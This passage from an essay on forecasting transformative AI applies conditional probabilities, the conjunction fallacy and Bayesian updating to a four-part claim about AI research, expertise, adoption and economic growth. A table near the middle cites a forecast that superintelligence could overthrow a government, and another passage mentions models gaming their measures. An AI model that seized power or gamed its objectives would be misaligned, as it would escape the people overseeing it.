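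The J-curve would explain why so many firms use AI and report no gain. It fits the software company less well, since output rose as soon as its developers started using AI. As with electrification, a delayed payoff at first looks the same as no payoff, so anyone who relies on the J-curve should give a date for the upturn, as Goldman did when it forecast a measurable effect from 2027.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a broader reason to expect delay in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but argue that people and institutions will set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. The programmer studies support their argument, because the gains shrank wherever human judgement was involved.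 But the software company changed quickly, moving most of its code review to AI within months with no visible drop in quality so far, so a human bottleneck seen in 2025 may be gone by 2027.

Others think AI could escape these limits by speeding up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's estimate covers AI's savings on existing tasks but leaves out what AI might add to science. The article argues that productivity growth could double even if AI only let more fields make advances by spending more on computing. An AI laboratory is also a single organisation that can adopt its own tools without waiting for hospitals or regulators. If AI helps build better AI, its capability could rise much faster than any estimate based on today's tasks allows.

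The weak-link argument applies to research too. If AI writes experiments faster but each one still needs scarce computing time or a person's judgement, progress speeds up only until those run short. AI could escape this limit only if it took over nearly all the essential steps, or if the remaining steps mattered less than they do in software. Even a drug or machine that AI invents quickly still needs trials, factories and customers. The case that AI research will speed up sharply therefore supports a forecast of capability much better than a forecast of GDP, unless AI also becomes able to do the work of adoption.

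### The fall in AI shares

AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance data centres, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

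A share price reflects the profits investors expect from one company, discounted for time and risk. It can fall because investors expect less from AI, but also because interest rates rise or because investors expect competition to pass the gains to customers. If AI models became cheap and interchangeable, as Slok describes, the companies that sell them would earn less while their customers would benefit.

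The internet is the usual precedent. The Nasdaq lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, yet American online retail sales rose from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $45 billion in 2002. Investors correctly expected the internet to matter but misjudged which companies would profit, and when. A crash can therefore happen while a technology is still spreading, but AI wouldn't necessarily recover from one as the internet did. Lisp machines never recovered after their makers collapsed in 1987.

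Falling share prices can also slow AI development. AI companies need outside money to build data centres, and capability forecasts such as Cotra's assume that spending on computing will keep growing. A long fall in share prices would therefore be a reason to move the forecast dates back somewhat. It would also hurt the economy directly by weakening consumer spending. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman estimate that gains in AI shares added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of American consumer spending over the past year.

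The same article reports that Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, expects AI's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. His forecast is about spending on AI, not its usefulness. If AI investment rises from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, it adds a point to growth, but if it then stays at 2%, the spending adds nothing more, however useful the data centres are. The peak would therefore not show that AI had disappointed, and Hatzius still expects the investment to raise productivity.

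## Putting a probability on a claim of transformative AI

Spending on data centres could level off in 2027, as Hatzius expects, while AI models keep improving. So a claim that AI will transform the world needs a separate probability for each of its parts, and a way to combine those probabilities.

The first half of our practice claim comes from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030. He gave no probabilities for these forecasts. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he once suggested on the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040.

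Expert AI could exist without many people using it, so the example adds two claims that Patel did not make: businesses will use it widely by 2032, and world economic growth will exceed 30% in some year by 2035.

| Part | Whose claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Patel | By the end of 2028, AI working alone does at least as well as a leading laboratory's best researchers on most of a random sample of month-long projects, in an outside evaluator's blind judgement |
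| Expertise | Patel | By the end of 2030, AI matches the best specialists in at least 18 of 20 fields listed today, on work done at a computer |
| Business use | Added | By the end of 2032, half of US businesses use AI in most of their functions, according to a government survey |
| Growth | Added | In some year up to 2035, world output after inflation is more than 30% higher than in any earlier year, according to the IMF |

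The tests for Patel's claims are less strict than his wording, since a single exception would make a claim about "every field" false. The business test counts only businesses that use AI for most functions, because counting any use would make the test too easy to pass. About a quarter of US businesses already use AI, but fewer than a third of those use it for more than a few functions, so at most about 8% of US businesses could meet the test's standard now. Going from 8% to 50% in six years would require growth of about 36% a year.

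The growth test compares output with every earlier year because recovery from a collapse can also produce fast growth. If world output fell by 25% in a war and recovered the next year, growth that year would be 33%. The 30% threshold is about ten times the present rate, and at that pace the economy doubles in under three years. A looser comparison with the industrial revolution would not settle the question. By one set of estimates, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so someone could argue that computers have already met that standard. AI could also change who holds power without speeding up growth, so failing the growth test would not show that AI had changed little.

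### A record for each part

Past forecasts give conflicting evidence on the research claim. Forecasts of AI's test scores have mostly been too low since 2020, while forecasts that machines would soon do whole jobs have been too high. Patel argues that AI research is more like the tests, because a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, which a computer can measure, and cares much less about why. He expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went from unreliable addition of four-digit numbers in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He also cites Anthropic's statement that its Claude models "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although that share depends heavily on what counts as leading.

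METR's time horizons give a rough check. If the longest horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will rise from 27 hours to about 3,300 hours by the end of 2028, or about 20 months of full-time work. If it goes back to doubling every seven months, it will reach about 320 hours, or two months. Both figures are extrapolated from tasks with checkable answers, and horizons on OpenAI's internal work seem to be about a tenth as long.

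The hardest objection to Patel's comparison with mathematics concerns measurement. Cindy Wu, a critic on X, told him that most of the work is turning a vague goal into something a model can work towards without gaming it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. But researchers will need new measures once a model does well on these, and his answer does not cover those. Probabilities of 45% and 60% for the research claim both seem defensible.

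The expertise claim depends on what happens once AI can do the research. Patel concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expects the result to be general because past breakthroughs were. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also proved good at generating images. Patel also paid for a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in anything else.

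Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this loop would run for long. With a fixed stock of chips and data, AI would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use them, and Erdil thinks there is little evidence that it would. He made this case to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave an even more urgent forecast, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

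| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows AI down | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | Self-reinforcing AI progress yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | 10–20% |

If the research claim has a 60% chance of coming true, and the expertise claim has a 50% chance given that it does, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. This is between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates, though it allows two more years.

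Past bundles are the better guide to the business claim. None of the thirteen amounts on the Deep Shift list was reached on time, and slow adoption caused most of McKinsey's error on the Internet of Things. But expert AI might help with its own installation, which none of those technologies could do. In the example, the business claim has a 50% probability if expert AI arrives by 2030, which leaves companies only two years to reorganise.

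The growth claim has the worst record behind it. GE forecast 1 to 1.5 extra points of American productivity growth, and the actual gain has been about a fifth of the lower figure. This claim requires some 27 extra points of growth across the world. Growth of 30% in 2026 would have added about $38 trillion, more than the entire American economy. Guyana has grown faster than that, but only because it is a small country that began pumping a great deal of oil. The probability stays above a few per cent because the claim is conditional on AI already doing expert work in nearly every field and most companies relying on it. Machines could then do much of the work of building more machines. Factories and power stations would still take time to build, so the example uses a probability of 30%, the least certain of the four.

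### Why one discount does not fit all four

It would be quicker to take the whole story and mark it down by a standard amount. McKinsey's rescoring shows what that does. Between 2015 and 2021 the firm cut the top of its estimate for 2025 by about 43%. Suppose someone in 2015 had guessed a discount of 43% and applied it to every setting (figures in billions of dollars a year):

| Setting | Top estimate in 2015 | After a 43% cut | Top estimate in 2021 |
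|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 3,700 | 2,109 | 1,750 |
| Work sites | 920 | 524 | 790 |
| Homes | 350 | 200 | 520 |
| Offices | 140 | 80 | 230 |
| All nine settings | 11,100 | 6,327 | 6,300 |

Applying the average discount gives a total that almost exactly matches the revised 2021 estimate, but the figure for homes is 62% too low and the figure for factories 21% too high. Chui and colleagues attribute the growth in consumer uses to faster adoption in the home than they had expected. A robot vacuum maker who applied the average discount would have planned for a market less than half the size of the revised estimate. The 2021 figures are also estimates, but the argument only requires that the values for different settings moved in different directions.

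Discounting every claim about AI equally because blockchain disappointed would make the same error, but a larger one. It would discount the research claim as much as the growth claim, even though recent forecasters have mostly been too cautious about research and nothing in the record supports optimism about growth.

### Multiplying the parts

The probability that all four parts come true is:

P(all) = P(R) × P(E given R) × P(B given R and E) × P(G given R, E and B)

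R, E, B and G stand for research, expertise, business use and growth. Each value after the first assumes that the earlier parts have already happened. With the values above, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 4.5%. It is easier to keep track of this as a count of a hundred possible futures:

| Part | Chance, given the parts before it | Futures left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 60% | 60 |
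| Expertise | 50% | 30 |
| Business use | 50% | 15 |
| Growth | 30% | 4 or 5 |

The right-hand column is more useful than the final number alone, because someone deciding whether to train as an AI researcher should look at the first row, while someone planning a pension fund should look at the last.

None of the four values is known to within 15 points. Lowering them all by 0.15 gives 0.45 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.8%, and raising them all by 0.15 gives 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.45 = 14%. The errors are related, since someone who is too impressed by AI will probably set all four values too high, so they would cancel less than independent errors would. The estimate is therefore about 5%, and plausibly anywhere from 1% to 14%. The total is most sensitive to the smallest value, growth. Raising it by 0.15 takes the total to 6.8%, while raising the research value by the same amount takes it only to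 5.6%.

### How detail makes a story seem likelier

Adding a condition to a claim can't make it more probable, but it often makes it sound more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy and published their main experiments on it in 1983. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, even though the second scenario can't happen without the first.

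Tversky and Kahneman thought people overestimate the probability of two events together when one seems to cause the other. Asked about an invasion followed by a diplomatic break, people judge how likely the break would be after an invasion, then rely on that high estimate when judging the probability of both events. Patel's forecast has the same structure. Automated research is a vivid reason to expect expert AI, so "AI automates its own research and then overtakes every human expert by 2030" can sound more likely than "AI overtakes every human expert by 2030."

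The same experiments suggest a way to reduce this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. In one group, 65% gave the second, narrower category the higher figure. The error rate fell to 25% when they asked for numbers out of 100 men, and to 11% when they also asked first how many of the men were over 55. Counting futures out of a hundred, as in the table above, applies the same method to forecasts.

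A different kind of detail also raises probabilities, and this one can be legitimate. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Listing the ways something could happen, which they call unpacking, raises its judged probability, and listing the ways it could fail lowers it. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above", which averaged 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

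Some of the doctors had presumably forgotten appendicitis, so the longer list improved their answers. But attention alone can also raise a probability. The researchers asked 52 expert physicians about a patient who had had a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, yet the average estimates added up to 164%. Philip Tetlock, who spent years scoring political experts, had them imagine detailed futures for Canada. According to *Mind Wide Open*, their probabilities added up to 158% afterwards, and they had become less accurate. The open-minded experts on the subject, who otherwise forecast best, were the most affected.

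Redelmeier and colleagues recommended unpacking the alternatives too, and comparing possibilities at the same level of detail. For the expertise claim, a forecaster would write out what 2030 looks like if Patel is wrong. AI might automate research and then run short of chips. Models might keep improving mainly where a computer can check the answer. Investors might stop paying for larger training runs, or governments might halt them. The probabilities of all the futures, including Patel's, should then add up to 100%.

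### How stages make it seem less likely

Splitting a claim into routes tends to raise the probability a forecaster gives it, while splitting it into stages tends to lower it. The crudest mistake with stages is to multiply the overall probabilities of linked stages as if they were independent. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of matching AI researchers by 2028 and a 30% chance of mastering every field by 2030, and can't do the second without the first. A forecaster who multiplies the two figures gets 18% for the chance of both. The right answer is 30%, because every future in which AI masters every field already includes matching AI researchers. Making this mistake with all four parts turns 4.5% into about 0.1%.

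Another way to go too low is to forget that a story can come true by a different route. The 4.5% is the chance that all four parts happen on time, which is the right number for someone judging the whole story. Someone who cares only about explosive growth should also count the futures in which AI research takes until 2029, or in which AI companies build their own factories before ordinary businesses have reorganised. Suppose that expert AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 even if the research claim misses its date, which raises its overall chance to 34%, and that wide business use follows half the time:

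| Future | Chance of this future | Chance of 30% growth in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI by 2030 and wide use by 2032 | 17% | 30% | 5.1% |
| Expert AI by 2030 without wide use by 2032 | 17% | 10% | 1.7% |
| No expert AI by 2030 | 66% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.1% |

The chance of 30% growth is therefore nearly double the chance of the full story, even though all the extra values are small.

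Yudkowsky calls the general pattern the multiple-stage fallacy: someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a tiny number. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

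Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low, since unlikely things happen, and Yudkowsky allows that a low starting figure may have been reasonable. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence. If Trump won the early states, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed in August, so the later stages should have had higher probabilities. Yudkowsky adds that people find it hard to imagine being that surprised, so they adjust too little even when they try.

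His other complaint is that people avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%. If someone split the four parts of the worked example into twelve, the twelve probabilities would have to average about 77% to keep the total at 4.5%. A forecaster who thought 70% was already bold and used it for every part would get 1.4%, despite having learned nothing new about AI.

Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should forecast this way. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and his objections are to breaking it or using overly cautious probabilities. He had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work as an extreme case. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional and that he had looked for other routes and found them unlikely. He wanted to see how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion,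 a participant in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time. That is one person's memory, but it is more evidence of a track record than the other side offered. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the answers come out too low even when the stages are conditional. If so, the remedy is to estimate the whole claim directly as well, and to look for the reason whenever the two figures are far apart.

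Promoters can use the same trick in reverse by listing many routes to transformative AI. If ten independent developments each have a 5% chance of bringing it about, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Rounding each chance up to 10%, which hardly anyone would notice, raises the total to about 65%.

### Hype as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a forecaster should make of the excitement itself:

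odds after = odds before × (share of successes that had hype ÷ share of failures that had hype)

In the invented set of 40 new technologies, 12 succeed, so the odds of success are 12 to 28, a probability of 30%. If promoters hyped 11 of the 12 successes and 24 of the 28 failures, the likelihood ratio for hype is 0.917 ÷ 0.857, or 1.07. Knowing that a technology was hyped therefore raises its chance of success only from 30% to 31%. Hype is nearly worthless as evidence here because nearly everything has it. A technology that nobody hyped would have a 20% chance of success, so the absence of hype is stronger evidence than its presence.

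Excitement about a technology justifies a lower probability of success only if promoters at the time made more noise about the failures than the successes. Sceptics who treat hype as a bad sign are relying on the 9% success rate from the same example, which counted only technologies that people later remembered as hype. "Hype" there already means hype that came to nothing, so a forecaster in 2026 can't apply the word to AI in that sense.

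What enthusiasts say can still be good evidence if it includes something that would be unlikely if they were wrong. METR's estimate that research at Anthropic now moves about twice as fast as a year ago meets this test, even with most of the supporting data redacted. The spending figures Patel quotes are weaker evidence. Over the summer, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000, but researchers at a company that believes in its agents would run up such bills whether or not the agents were worth the money.

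Ten enthusiasts also provide much less than ten times the evidence of one, because their views aren't independent. Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, helped Patel research his essay, and Patel had debated the question on and off his podcast for months before he changed his mind. Agreement between Patel and Kokotajlo therefore reflects one argument that persuaded two people.

### Signs of a badly judged number

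A forecaster has probably taken over the story along with the evidence if:

- the probability went up when someone explained how it would happen, and no new fact came with the explanation
- the growth claim has nearly the same probability as the research claim
- the date for building the AI has become the date for its effects
- most of the support traces back to a few people who talk to one another
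- no event in the next two years would lower the number.

The signs of overcorrection are harder to spot, because they look like good judgement:

- Every part has had the same discount.
- The reason for doubting what AI can do is something that happened to blockchain or smart cities.
- The list of stages got longer after the first total came out uncomfortably high.
- No stage has a value above 80%, not even one that is nearly complete.
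- The forecast assumes that if Patel's route fails, nothing else can lead to the same place.
- A fall in AI share prices has lowered the estimate for capability as well as the estimates for profit and investment.
- The number is the same as in 2022.

### What should change each number

Each part needs its own evidence, and a forecaster should write down in advance what would count:

| Part | Raise it if | Lower it if |
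|---|---|---|
| Research | METR's longest horizon passes 300 hours by the end of 2027 | It is still under 100 hours by then |
| Expertise | Models learn unfamiliar video games as fast as people do | AI automates research, and a year later the gains are still mostly on checkable tasks |
| Business use | 15% of US businesses use AI in most functions by the end of 2028 | The share is still under 10% |
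| Growth | A large economy grows by 10% in a year without a preceding slump | Companies that have rebuilt themselves around AI are no more productive than the rest |

The thresholds in the first row come from extrapolating the two doubling times, 3.6 and 7 months, to December 2027. METR may struggle to measure tasks that long, so an unclear result is quite likely and should not change the probability. The 15% in the third row is the share of businesses needed by December 2027 to stay on course for half in 2032.

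Erdil's predictions for 2027 give another test of the expertise claim. His median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If neither happens, even the cautious side of that debate was too optimistic, and 50% for the expertise claim is too high. Kokotajlo thinks it only slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, so his being wrong would be weaker evidence.

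People usually revise their probabilities too little when new evidence arrives. In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, when events surprised them, experts who drew on many ideas moved their probabilities about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, and experts devoted to one big theory moved 19% as far. Suppose METR's horizon does pass 300 hours in 2027, and that this was three times as likely if the research claim comes true as if it doesn't. The 60% should then become 82%. Experts who drew on many ideas would move only to about 73%, and those devoted to one theory to 64%.

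Even the full change raises the probability of the whole story only from 4.5% to 6.1%, because the later parts still have to happen. Equally strong evidence about growth would raise it to 8.4%.
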